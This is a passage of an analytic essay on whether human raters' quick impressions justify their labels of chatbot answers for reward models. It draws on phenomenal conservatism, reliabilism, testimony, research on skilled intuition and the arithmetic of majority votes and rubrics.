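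Ethical intuitionists similarly claim that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. In Huemer's encyclopedia entry, the example is pushing a man in front of a moving train. The act seems wrong, and in the absence of defeaters that is reason enough to believe it is wrong. Robert Audi, whose version doesn't depend on phenomenal conservatism, holds that some general moral principles are self-evident, so that anyone who understands them well enough is justified in accepting them. He also distinguishes conclusions of inference, which a person derives from premises, from conclusions of reflection, which a person reaches by considering a case as a whole. The second kind describes well what a rater does when she weighs a wrong date against a friendlier tone and reaches an overall verdict.

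Intuitionism best supports labels about harm when the harm is visible in the output. If a chatbot mocks a bereaved user, a rater can see that the reply is cruel without a theory of cruelty. Her moral intuition is little help in judging whether a paragraph of chemistry would be useful to a poisoner, because that depends on facts that may not be clear from the paragraph.

### What a rater has when an answer strikes her as better

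Philosophers also disagree about what an intuition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes three families of account.

Some philosophers identify intuitions with beliefs. David Lewis called them opinions, and a more careful version counts only beliefs that a person forms without conscious inference. But an intuition can remain after a person stops believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after a person has measured them and found them equal. Similarly, a statement in a logical paradox can still seem true to someone who knows it is false.

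Others identify intuitions with dispositions to believe. Peter van Inwagen suggests that some intuitions are tendencies that move people towards accepting something without taking them all the way. This view counts too many things as intuitions. A woman may be disposed to believe that there is a dog behind her, because she would believe it if she turned round, without having any intuition about dogs.

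On the third account, an intuition is a distinct conscious state, the kind of seeming that Huemer relies on. George Bealer describes considering a law of logic that at first seems neither true nor false and then, after a moment's thought, just seems true. Timothy Williamson replies that he finds in himself only a conscious inclination to believe.

Defining an immediate judgement as a verdict that the rater doesn't consciously infer is close to the first account. This definition suits her final verdict but not the impression behind it, because she can resist an impression. If she knows that she has a weakness for confident prose, answer A may strike her as more convincing and she may still choose B. The third account easily describes this as a case where it seems to her that A is better but she doesn't believe it. Anyone who shares Williamson's doubts could call her impression a conscious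 inclination instead, though a person can be inclined to believe something because she wants it to be true. The second account best describes a rater who finds two answers almost equal and leans towards one, since the form gives her lean the same label as a firm belief.

A more serious problem is that philosophers are mostly writing about a different kind of impression from a rater's. The Stanford entry on intuition is about intuitions such as the one that a square can't have five sides. It explicitly sets aside the hunches of practitioners, such as a neonatal nurse who senses that a baby has sepsis, a firefighter who senses which way a fire will go or a chess player who sees a good move, and assumes that these are a different kind of state. A rater's impressions are mostly closer to the nurse's. Understanding the words "square" and "five" is enough to see that no square has five sides, but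 a rater can understand every word of an answer about tax law and have no idea whether it is right.

Arguments like Audi's, that understanding alone justifies an intuition, therefore don't carry over to most labels. Huemer's principle does apply to them, because it covers every kind of seeming. But it gives the nurse and a first-day trainee the same initial justification. They differ in how the nurse acquired her hunches, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined in their joint work on skilled intuition.

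### Clearer and more correct

Suppose a user asks why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Answer A says that the Moon doesn't spin, so we always see the same face. Answer B says that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the Earth, which keeps one side towards us. Answer A seems clearer and more correct to a rater who knows no astronomy.

The rater's impression has two contents, and she can check one more directly than the other. She followed A at once and had to reread B, so she has good justification for believing that A is clearer, at least to her. Huemer suggests that seeming to be in pain and being in pain may be the same state, which would leave no room for error. Her judgement of clarity is a little less certain, because she may have misunderstood the answer or other readers may find it harder, but most of the evidence is in front of her.

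The claim that A is more correct is about the Moon, and it is false, because a Moon that didn't spin would show us all its sides over an orbit. Huemer's principle still gives the rater some justification for believing A, since it seems true to her and false beliefs can be justified. But she could easily lose this justification. If she walked round a friend's chair while always facing the same wall, the friend would see her front, sides and back, which would give her a rebutting defeater. She would have an undercutting defeater if she remembered that she knows no astronomy and that false explanations often read well, a risk that experiments on misleading cues have measured. Most adults already know this much about themselves. So on a subject she doesn't know, a rater will usually have a defeater before she starts, and her impression of correctness gives her little or no justification.

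The label "A is better" combines a judgement about clarity with one about correctness. The rater's good reasons for thinking A is clearer therefore end up supporting a reward for incorrect astronomy. If the form had asked about clarity and correctness separately, the developer could have accepted her judgement on clarity and sent the question of correctness to someone who knew astronomy.

### Impressions with bad causes

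The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception* retells a case of Markie's in which two friends are prospecting for gold. One has learned to identify it through long experience, starting from a list of rules that he consciously applied. The other is a novice, and a yellow nugget looks like gold to him too because he badly wants to find some. If a seeming justifies belief regardless of its cause, both men have prima facie justification for believing that the nugget is gold. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. A rater resembles the novice if the shorter answer seems better to her because she wants to finish her shift.

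Tucker's *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* defends the claim that perceptual seemings justify beliefs, though he admits that cases where desire shapes the seeming sometimes trouble him. He points out that the wishful prospector will normally know that he can't tell gold from fool's gold, and so has a defeater. This doesn't fully answer critics who deny that the man has even prima facie justification. Tucker's main argument is that rival theories have the same trouble or worse, but he concedes that this doesn't refute the objection. He also notes that a desire can improve perception. A child eager to find Easter eggs may notice signs of them that she would otherwise have missed, and a rater keen to find bugs may read code more sharply for the same reason.

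In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer argues that an impression with an irrational cause can still justify a belief if the person doesn't know about the cause. In his example, a man writes in his diary that he stroked a black cat that day, when he didn't. Ten years later, he has forgotten this, reads the entry and believes it. His belief is reasonable, and it would be just as reasonable if an irrational belief had led him to write the entry. *How wishful seeing is not like wishful thinking* (2017) offers a different defence by disputing the comparison between seeing something because one wants to and believing it because one wants to.

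The diary example is persuasive about the man who reads the entry, but a friend who watched him write it and knew it was false would be foolish to treat his later belief as evidence that he had stroked a cat. A developer can be in the friend's position. A rater who doesn't know that flattery sways her may be justified in thinking the flattering answer better, but a developer who has read the research on flattery is not justified in relying on her judgement. Huemer therefore defends the rater's belief but doesn't justify using it as a reward label.

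An impression can also come from an old belief. Hanna (2010), in *Against Phenomenal Conservatism*, imagines someone who believes that a politician is corrupt but isn't thinking about it. Her evidence had fallen just short of justifying the belief. When she sees the politician on television, the thought comes to mind unexpectedly, and she mistakes it for a gut feeling. It now seems to her that the politician is corrupt, and she has no defeater, so by Huemer's principle she gains some justification, which may be enough to make the belief justified. The belief would then have justified itself, which Hanna considers absurd.

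Hanna considers two replies. Defenders could make an exception for beliefs that return as impressions. But the person can't tell these impressions from others, so the exception would depend on something outside her point of view, and Huemer's theory makes justification depend only on how things seem to her. Defenders could instead accept that such beliefs justify themselves, but the theory is supposed to explain how beliefs get justification from something other than beliefs. A defender might also use the diary example here, since the woman has lost track of where her thought came from.

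Whichever side is right, the case shows a risk in counting each label as separate evidence. Suppose a rater once decided, on thin evidence, that answers with bullet points are better, and every such answer has struck her as better since. Her next fifty labels would repeat that opinion about bullet points rather than provide fifty independent observations.

### Impressions that need more support than others

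Huemer's principle applies to seemings with any content, which makes it convenient but hard to defend. In another of Markie's examples, a man looks at a walnut tree and, for no apparent reason, it seems to him that somebody planted it on 24 April 1914. Huemer replies that any normal adult knows that nobody can tell when a tree was planted just by looking at it, and so has a defeater for that belief.

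Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Not So Phenomenal!*, give a harder case, because nothing in it is bizarre. A person looks carefully at two sticks, and they seem to be exactly the same length. In the example, the chance that the sticks are exactly equal is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that they are nearly equal is 1 in 100. There is also an even chance that the person has perfect eyesight, in which case sticks seem exactly equal to her only when they are. If her eyesight is imperfect, nearly equal sticks seem exactly equal one time in ten, and exactly equal sticks seem so nine times in ten.

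Out of 10 million pairs of sticks, 100 are exactly equal and 100,000 are nearly equal. A perfect eye sees 50 of the exactly equal pairs and reports all 50 as matching. An imperfect eye sees the other 50 and reports 45 as matching, but it reports 5,000 of the 50,000 nearly equal pairs it sees as matching too. Of the 5,095 pairs that seem to match, only 95 (about 2%) do.

The impression raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to almost 1 in 50, so it provides some evidence, as Huemer's cautious wording requires, but a match is still far less likely than not. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object to the stronger claim that a seeming provides enough justification for belief unless something defeats it. One could call the rarity of equal sticks a defeater, but they argue that the principle is empty if unlikely content always counts as one. Huemer answers a related objection in *Evidence Is Seemings*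 by saying that lines never look exactly equal, only roughly so. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think this kind of answer is too narrow, because the same problem arises wherever the thing that seems true is rare and something common looks just like it.

Raters regularly judge outputs whose flaws are hard to see. Most readers can't tell a flawless proof from one with a subtle mistake. If such mistakes are common, the impression that a proof is flawless is weak evidence that it is.

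The difficulty grows with the amount that a rater has to judge at once. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that if something that looks red and round has a 60% chance of being red and an independent 60% chance of being round, the chance that it is both is only 36%. A long answer may contain twenty factual claims. If a rater's impression of each claim is right 95% of the time and her errors are independent, the chance that she is right about all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Her impression that the whole answer is correct therefore deserves far less trust than her impression of any single claim in it.

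### Reflecting on an impression

Moretti accepts for the sake of argument that seemings justify beliefs, but argues that this justification is easy to lose. A person who sees a cat on a mat is at first justified in believing that it is there. Then she notices that she is having a visual impression of a cat and wonders what caused it. It could be a cat, a hallucination or a clever camouflage. If she has no independent reason to rule out the misleading causes, the impression no longer justifies her belief. If she does, she may still be justified, but now by an inference from the fact that she has the impression to its most plausible cause.

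Moretti doesn't think people should constantly check the causes of their impressions, which would overwhelm them, and he accepts that everyday beliefs nobody reflects on keep their justification. A defender of Huemer might object that imagining a misleading cause is not evidence for it. Moretti replies that once a person sees that her impression could have arisen without a cat, having the impression no longer seems a good enough reason to believe there is one. McCain and Moretti (2025), in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism and phenomenal explanationism*, return to the problem and defend a rival theory, on which seemings justify beliefs through what best explains the seemings. McAllister (2024), in *Seeming and reflective awareness*, argues that the rival theory handles the problem no better and that Huemer's theory gives the better answer to scepticism.

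The reply to Moretti is plausible for far-fetched causes, since few people stop believing they see a cat because they have thought of hallucinations. It is less plausible for raters, because the causes that might mislead them are ordinary. Suppose a developer's instructions warn raters not to reward an answer for sounding confident. A rater who takes the warning seriously will ask whether an answer seems right because of its tone. She then needs some other ground for her verdict, such as checking the claim or knowing the subject. The warning may well improve her labels, but it does so by making her stop relying on bare impressions.

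### From the rater to the developer

Suppose none of these objections succeeds, and a rater is justified in believing that answer A is better because it seems better to her. The developer, like the flatmate who found the note on the milk carton, has no such impression of his own, so Huemer's principle doesn't directly justify him in believing it. He can get her justification only through testimony, the philosophers' word for being told something.

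Hume argued in his 1748 essay on miracles that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. A hearer therefore needs evidence in a speaker's favour. Philosophers call this reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary evidence. Elizabeth Fricker defends a modern version in which the hearer must assess the particular speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. The opposing view goes back to Thomas Reid, who argued in 1764 that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that a child who refused to believe anyone without evidence would never learn much. Tyler Burge and other recent defenders hold that hearers may accept what they are told unless they have a reason not to.

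If Hume and Fricker are right, a developer can't rely on a rater's click until he knows something about her. He can't see her face or hear her hesitate, so he needs other evidence, such as a screening test or her past verdicts. If Reid and Burge are right, the developer seems to be in a much better position, because trust would be the default both when the rater believes her impression and when the developer believes the rater.

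But a click probably doesn't count as telling anyone anything. If you make a passer-by point either left or right, he hasn't told you the way to the station, because he would have pointed even if he had no idea. Similarly, a rater whose form accepts only A or B has to choose even if he can't tell which is better. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors answer "can't tell", which made the remaining clicks more like assertions. Reid's view also gives a developer little help when raters disagree. If 70 raters choose one answer and 30 the other, he can't believe them all. Siding with the majority makes sense if the raters are right more often than not and don't share the same mistake, but those are claims about their accuracy, which default trust doesn't establish.

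Even if the rater's justification transferred perfectly to the developer, he would have only the justification she had. In the Moon example, he would receive her good justification for thinking that A is clearer and her very weak justification for thinking that A is correct, combined in one label.

Matters of taste raise a further difficulty. Kant defended immediate verdicts against the critics' rules, but he also held that a hundred voices praising a poem can't make a man find it beautiful. He learns only that other people like it. On this view, a developer who collects raters' verdicts on style learns what pleased them but acquires no judgement of his own about which answer is better written. Hume, by contrast, took the joint verdict of good critics as the standard for everyone else. But his critics had to have practised, made comparisons and put their prejudices aside, and a developer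 can't tell from a click whether a rater has done so.

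## The view that an impression counts only if raters have a good record

A developer can't tell the experienced prospector from the novice by a click alone. Reliabilists think this difference decides whether a belief is justified. In their view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, however that process feels to the person who has the belief. By "reliability" they mean accuracy, not consistency.

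### The process behind the belief

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrived at the theory by looking at unjustified beliefs. He suggests that during the Watergate affair, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that they couldn't doubt Richard Nixon's honesty, however bad the evidence became. Their total conviction wouldn't justify the belief, because its cause was a poor one. People also think of beliefs as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, hasty generalisation or mere hunches, which often produce errors. They think of beliefs from ordinary perception, memory and careful reasoning as justified, and these processes mostly produce truths.

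A belief is also better justified when beliefs formed the same way are more often right. A hiker who clearly sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than one who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses are more often wrong. This doesn't count against every quick judgement, since Goldman accepts that people can see a simple logical truth very fast without being able to break the process into steps.

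The believer also doesn't need to know that the process is accurate, or be able to give a reason. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence but has forgotten the evidence can still be justified in believing it. On this theory, the nurse is justified in believing that a baby is ill but the first-day trainee isn't, even if the baby looks the same to both.

In Stewart Cohen's objection to reliabilism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demon deceives people whose experiences and beliefs are exactly like ours. Their beliefs are nearly all false, yet they seem as justified as we are. This is a good objection to a theory of when people are being reasonable, but it needn't worry a developer, who cares more about getting correct labels than about whether the raters are blameless.

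*The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) discusses a case about clairvoyance that creates the opposite difficulty. Many philosophers would deny that beliefs formed through accurate clairvoyance were justified. A new rater with an undiscovered talent for spotting bad legal advice is in a similar position. Even if Goldman is right that her verdicts are justified from her first day, the developer has no grounds to rely on them until he learns of her talent.

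The views therefore differ most in practice over a rater with no record. A phenomenal conservative trusts her impression by default. Goldman thinks whether it justifies the label depends on how accurate she actually is, whether or not anyone knows it. Other philosophers think nobody should rely on an impression until somebody has checked its source.

### Checking the instrument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. People can check a thermometer, but Cummins (1998) argued in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* that they can't check philosophical intuitions.

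Cummins's example was Galileo's telescope, which showed mountains on the Moon. Galileo's opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had created them. Cummins thought the proper response was to point it at something of known size, shape, distance and colour and see what distortions it introduced. This is calibration, and it requires some way of knowing those properties without using the instrument.

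Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* explains why Cummins thought intuitions fail this test. Other people's intuitions can't supply the answers to check against, even if those people are experts, because nobody has calibrated the experts either. Questions on which everyone already agrees don't test anybody. The remaining source of answers is a complete theory of the subject, and someone who had one could answer every question without intuition. Cummins concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

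One reply, much like Huemer's to BonJour, is that the standard is too strict for anything to meet. An ophthalmologist who tests a patient's sight with a letter chart relies on his own sight to read the chart. He could check his eyes against touch or hearing, but then somebody would have to check those too. Irikefe concludes that Cummins's standard would discredit eyesight along with intuition. But this reply gives no reason to think that any particular intuition is accurate.

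A more useful reply weakens the standard. In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues proposed that people can check an instrument on part of its range and then trust it on the rest, if they understand how it works well enough to expect it to perform the same there. Galileo had to do something like this with the telescope. Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery's observation that people checked it against towers and other objects on Earth, never against craters on the Moon, and that opponents such as Martin Horky used this gap against Galileo.

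Weinberg and his colleagues thought that philosophers couldn't yet calibrate their intuitions this way, because they had no account of why trust in everyday judgements should extend to strange imaginary cases. Irikefe answers that there is such an account, since people decide whether a character in a thought experiment knows something with the same ability they use to decide whether a friend does. This is plausible for realistic cases, and Irikefe recommends that philosophers rely on cases that could easily happen.

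Developers can check impressions more easily than philosophers can, because they can run code and look up dates without relying on anyone's impressions. But they still face a version of Cummins's dilemma. A developer who could easily check every output wouldn't need raters, and one who couldn't check any would have no evidence that his raters were accurate. In practice, developers can check some of the raters' verdicts and extrapolate to the rest, as Galileo did with his telescope.

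A rater's record on items with checkable answers may overstate their reliability on other items, because checkable items may be easier to judge. A rater who correctly marks the answers to fifty short history questions may do much worse on a long answer about a disputed treaty. For qualities such as warmth, the only answer key may be the designers' own judgements, in which case the test measures how closely the rater agrees with the designers.

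The developer also has to decide which judgements count towards a rater's record. This is a practical form of what philosophers call the generality problem, which Goldman himself raised. If a process is defined so narrowly that it covers only one judgement, its record is either perfect or hopeless. If it is defined too broadly, its average hides large differences. A rater who is right 70% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time about grammar and 50% of the time, no better than chance, about tax law. Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant processes should not depend on a belief's subject matter, but a rater's accuracy often does. Research on expertise gives a better idea of how to group judgements.

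### When quick judgements become skilled

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein began their joint work expecting to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successful hunches of people such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent his showing how often intuition fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they agreed about most of what mattered. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind information from memory that provides the answer.

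They give the example of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses closely about particular incidents and found a range of cues they had been using. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

For an intuition of this kind to be skilled, Kahneman and Klein argue, two conditions have to hold.

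1. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could notice and what is true or will happen next. A building gives signs before it collapses. A share price gives almost none about where it will go, because if public information could predict the price, buyers and sellers would already have used it.
2. The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

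Practice without good feedback can make judgement worse. Kahneman and Klein borrow Robin Hogarth's idea of a wicked environment, in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he spread the disease.

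Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Such professionals, and anyone watching them, have difficulty telling where their skill ends.

A rater's confidence doesn't show whether their impression is reliable. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible value, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. He and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, not how good it is. A rater could therefore be very sure of an answer that repeats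 one false claim in five consistent ways.

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Meteorologists are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make forecasts every day and learn within 24 hours whether they were right.

### Applying the conditions to raters

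Grammar meets both conditions for a fluent reader, because the cues are on the page and she has had a lifetime of correction. Tone mostly meets them too. Kahneman and Klein say that anyone can hear tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone, and people learn quickly from others' faces when they have been too blunt. But a rater learned tone from the people around her, so she may misjudge how an answer will sound to a teenager or to a reader in another country.

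Intuition also suits code that can be run, as long as the rater has spent years running code. Each crash gave her prompt, clear feedback, which justifies trusting her judgement of a new function even if she doesn't run it. Her experience gives less reason to trust her on whether the code is secure or easy to maintain, because those flaws may take months to appear, and by then someone else may be dealing with them.

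Factual answers are harder to judge immediately. The words of a false sentence may contain no sign that it is false, so the valid cues come from knowledge of the subject. A historian may sense at once that a date is wrong, while a layperson can go only on how the sentence sounds. Kahneman and Klein describe how people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A rater asked whether an explanation of tax law is correct may in effect report whether it is clear. She could avoid this by looking the answer up, but then her verdict would not be immediate.

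Long-term advice meets neither condition. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business. The result may take years and will depend on many things besides the advice. Even a rater who heard how it turned out would never learn what would have happened if the user had followed the other answer. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem for managers, who see how the people they hired perform but not how the people they turned away would have performed. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which Kahneman and Klein cite, found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Raters can still judge parts of such an answer well, including whether it addresses the user's question or omits an obvious danger.

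### What raters learn on the job

A rater's skill can come from an earlier career, but many raters have to learn it while rating, and how well they learn depends on the feedback they get. When Ouyang and colleagues answered their raters' questions about edge cases, for example, the raters learned what the researchers wanted, not whether an answer had helped the person who asked.

More recent work at OpenAI looks similar in this respect. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses against an instruction guide. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* (2026) adds that they compare four responses and score each from 1 to 7. A user will normally have seen at most one or two of the four, so nobody can report an outcome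 for the rest.

If a rater's job is to predict the designers' wishes, feedback about agreement is what she needs. It can be quick and clear, and she can become very good at the job. But the designers' wishes may change. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* (2026) relays a contractor's description of guidelines that change often and are sometimes hard to reconcile.

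On matters of fact, the same feedback can do harm. Suppose the staff who check a rater's work wrongly believe that a certain medicine is safe in pregnancy. They correct her each time she marks an answer wrong for calling it safe, and eventually such answers seem right to her. She now has a strong intuition and a good record by her employer's measure, but she shares the checkers' false belief. This is a wicked environment, like the typhoid ward.

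Many raters also get less preparation than the two conditions require. In a survey of 160 American data workers for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those given estimated completion times felt that the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns for these workers, and it surveyed several kinds of data worker, so the figures may not describe those who compare chatbot answers. But if they are even roughly right for those raters, a developer shouldn't assume that someone who rates well on one task will rate well on the next.

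### How much a vote is worth

Suppose one of two answers, A and B, is better, and a rater picks the better one 70% of the time, whether that is A or B. She is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to choose A if A is better as she is if B is better. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much her choice of A should change the developer's confidence that A is better.

If he began with no idea which answer was better, his odds on A go from 1:1 to 2.3:1, and he should now be 70% sure that A is better. But if he began 80% sure that B was better, perhaps because a much stronger model wrote it, his odds on A go from 1:4 to about 2.3:4, and he should still give A only a 37% chance of being better. The ratio depends on the rater's record, not her confidence, so it stays at 2.3 even if she feels 90% sure. Using her confidence instead would give 0.9/0.1, or 9.

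A ratio of 2.3 is weak evidence, so developers may want several raters per item. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, three things can happen that produce a correct majority:

- all five are right, with probability 0.7^5, or 16.8%
- exactly four are right, with probability 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3, or 36.0%
- exactly three are right, with probability 10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2, or 30.9%.

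The total is about 84%. Further raters push it towards 100%, a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

Now suppose that one item in five contains a cue that misleads everyone, such as a confident tone in a false answer, and that each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the other four. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. A majority of five is right 98.4% of the time on the ordinary items and always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 79% of the time overall (0.8 × 98.4%).

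| Raters per item | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if one item in five misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

Adding raters cannot raise the last column above 80%. Combining votes corrects independent errors, because they tend to cancel out, but not shared ones. A developer who knew only that each rater was right 70% of the time couldn't tell which column described their raters.

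In the second case, a unanimous vote is also less reliable than a 4–1 vote. Out of 10,000 items, 2,000 mislead every rater and so get a 5–0 vote for the wrong answer. Of the other 8,000, about 4,100 get a 5–0 vote for the right one. Unanimous votes are therefore right only about 67% of the time, while 4–1 votes are right more than 99% of the time, because a single dissent shows that the item isn't one that misleads everyone. If errors were independent, a 5–0 vote would be right almost 99% of the time.

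Real cues rarely mislead everyone, but when most people make the same mistake, adding voters makes the verdict worse. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. At some American universities, about 90% of students got it wrong. One student from such a university has about a 10% chance of being right, while a majority of five has less than a 1% chance.

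Raters may make the same mistakes because they grew up with the same misconceptions, follow the same instructions, learn from the same checkers or consult the same chatbot. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools in their reviews. If five raters each ask the same model which answer is better and copy its reply, the developer gets only one independent judgement.

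A reward model can reduce random errors in much the same way as a vote. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements and compared the two on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they didn't have the day-to-day variation in how people judge similar cases.

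By the same reasoning, a reward model could be more accurate than the raters who trained it, which is a good argument for using one when their errors are mostly random. But it would still learn any error they made consistently, and would learn such errors most strongly, because the scoring formula puts the widest gaps between answers' scores where raters agree most. With raters who are right 87.5% of the time, the best-fitting gap on an ordinary item is the natural logarithm of 87.5/12.5, or about 1.9. If every rater picks the wrong answer, the choices on that item alone would push the gap towards infinity.

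Putting one better rater on a panel doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer replaces one of the five with a specialist who is never misled by the cue. Under majority rule, the other four still outvote her on the items where the cue misleads them. To benefit from her judgement, the developer has to know which kinds of item mislead the others, know that she has a good record on those items, and let her decide them alone.

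## The view that a label needs stated reasons, and whether giving reasons helps

A rater's record shows how often she is right, but it doesn't explain any particular choice. If a doctor and a layperson both prefer answer A, they give the same label, even if the doctor noticed that B recommends a dangerous dose and the layperson liked A's tone. On the most demanding view, a developer shouldn't base a reward on a verdict until the rater has given a reason that somebody else can examine.

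Developers already collect raters' stated reasons in several ways. But the view that a label needs them depends on people knowing the reasons for their preferences, and psychologists have doubted this for half a century.

### What a reason adds

In the earlier example, a rater preferred the answer that claimed the Moon doesn't spin. If the form asks her why, she may write, "It explains correctly that the Moon doesn't spin." Anyone who knows astronomy can reject that label in a few seconds. If she writes "easier to follow" instead, the developer knows to treat the label as evidence only of clarity. Without her reason, they couldn't reject the label so quickly or know to limit it to clarity.

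Reasons can also show that a rater is relying on the wrong feature. If a rater who favours bullet points writes "well laid out" next to forty of her fifty labels, the developer can see that she is repeating one opinion. This works only if she knows that the layout swayed her.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave special weight to considered judgements, which people make when their sense of justice is least likely to be distorted. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He proposed testing general principles against the remaining judgements and revising either until they agreed, a state he called reflective equilibrium. A tired rater hurrying to meet a daily quota is far from the conditions for considered judgement, so her first reaction has less authority than the verdict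 she would reach after a rest and a second look.

But Rawls's argument supports reflection more than it supports stated reasons. In a 1951 paper, he required considered judgements to be intuitive, meaning that people hadn't reached them by consciously applying principles. Otherwise, using them to test those principles would be circular. The rater who reread two poems about a goldfish for ten minutes could therefore have a considered judgement without having any reasons they could write down. Reflection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Cummins, whose argument about Galileo's telescope comes from a paper criticising reflective equilibrium, complained that judgements and principles can fit together perfectly without anybody having checked the judgements.

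The demand for reasons has to stop somewhere, as the regress argument showed. In a sensible version of the view, a rater must give one or two reasons beyond "it's better", ending with something another person can check. Even this requirement would have excluded the neonatal nurses' verdicts, which were worth acting on before the nurses could explain them.

### Ways of collecting reasons

Reasons can enter the process at different points. The table uses the example of two answers about a tax deadline.

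| Method | When the reason comes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or rubric | Before the rater sees the answers | "A good answer gives the correct deadline" |
| Guided reflection | Before the rater starts labelling | The rater discusses with a chatbot what makes a tax answer good |
| Supplied explanation | Alongside the answers | A language model highlights the date and comments that it looks out of date |
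| Marked text | While the rater reads | The rater highlights the date and ticks "inaccurate" |
| Written rationale | Usually after the choice | "B has the right date" |

Sparrow's raters worked with rules, such as the one against giving financial advice. Rubric-based rewards, which became common in 2025 and 2026, extend this idea and can replace the overall comparison. An expert or a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and assigns points to each criterion. A language model then checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward depends on the points earned. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria that 262 physicians helped write.

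A rubric lets the developer trace each point to a reason. For the tax question, a rubric might give five points for the correct deadline, three for mentioning the penalty for missing it and two for plain language, and take away five for inventing a form that doesn't exist. An answer that gives the right deadline in plain language but omits the penalty earns seven points out of ten, or two if it also invents a form.

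Rubrics still involve immediate judgement. Whoever gave the deadline five points and plain language two probably chose those weights by feel, and raters also judge by impression whether a paragraph is plain. But a rubric makes each judgement smaller, and people are more likely to judge one date correctly than a whole answer. The main weakness of rubrics is that they can leave something out, so an answer can meet every criterion and still insult the user if no criterion covers insults.

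### Explaining a choice already made

Asking raters for a sentence of explanation after each choice is simple, but the psychological evidence on this method is the most discouraging. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In its best-known example, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences they thought they had noticed.

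Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked why they like something tend to offer a plausible theory of what would make someone like it. Their reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is obvious and inaccurate when it is something odd, like position. A rater who rejects an answer because its date is wrong will probably say so, but one who prefers an answer because she read it first will probably give some other reason.

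*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) disputes the common reading of the stockings case as proof that introspection is untrustworthy, arguing that this reading mistakes what introspection is about. This matters for raters because a rationale can contain two different claims. If a woman explains that she chose the fourth pair because it felt smoother, she may be right that it felt smoother to her, but she is wrong about what made it feel that way.

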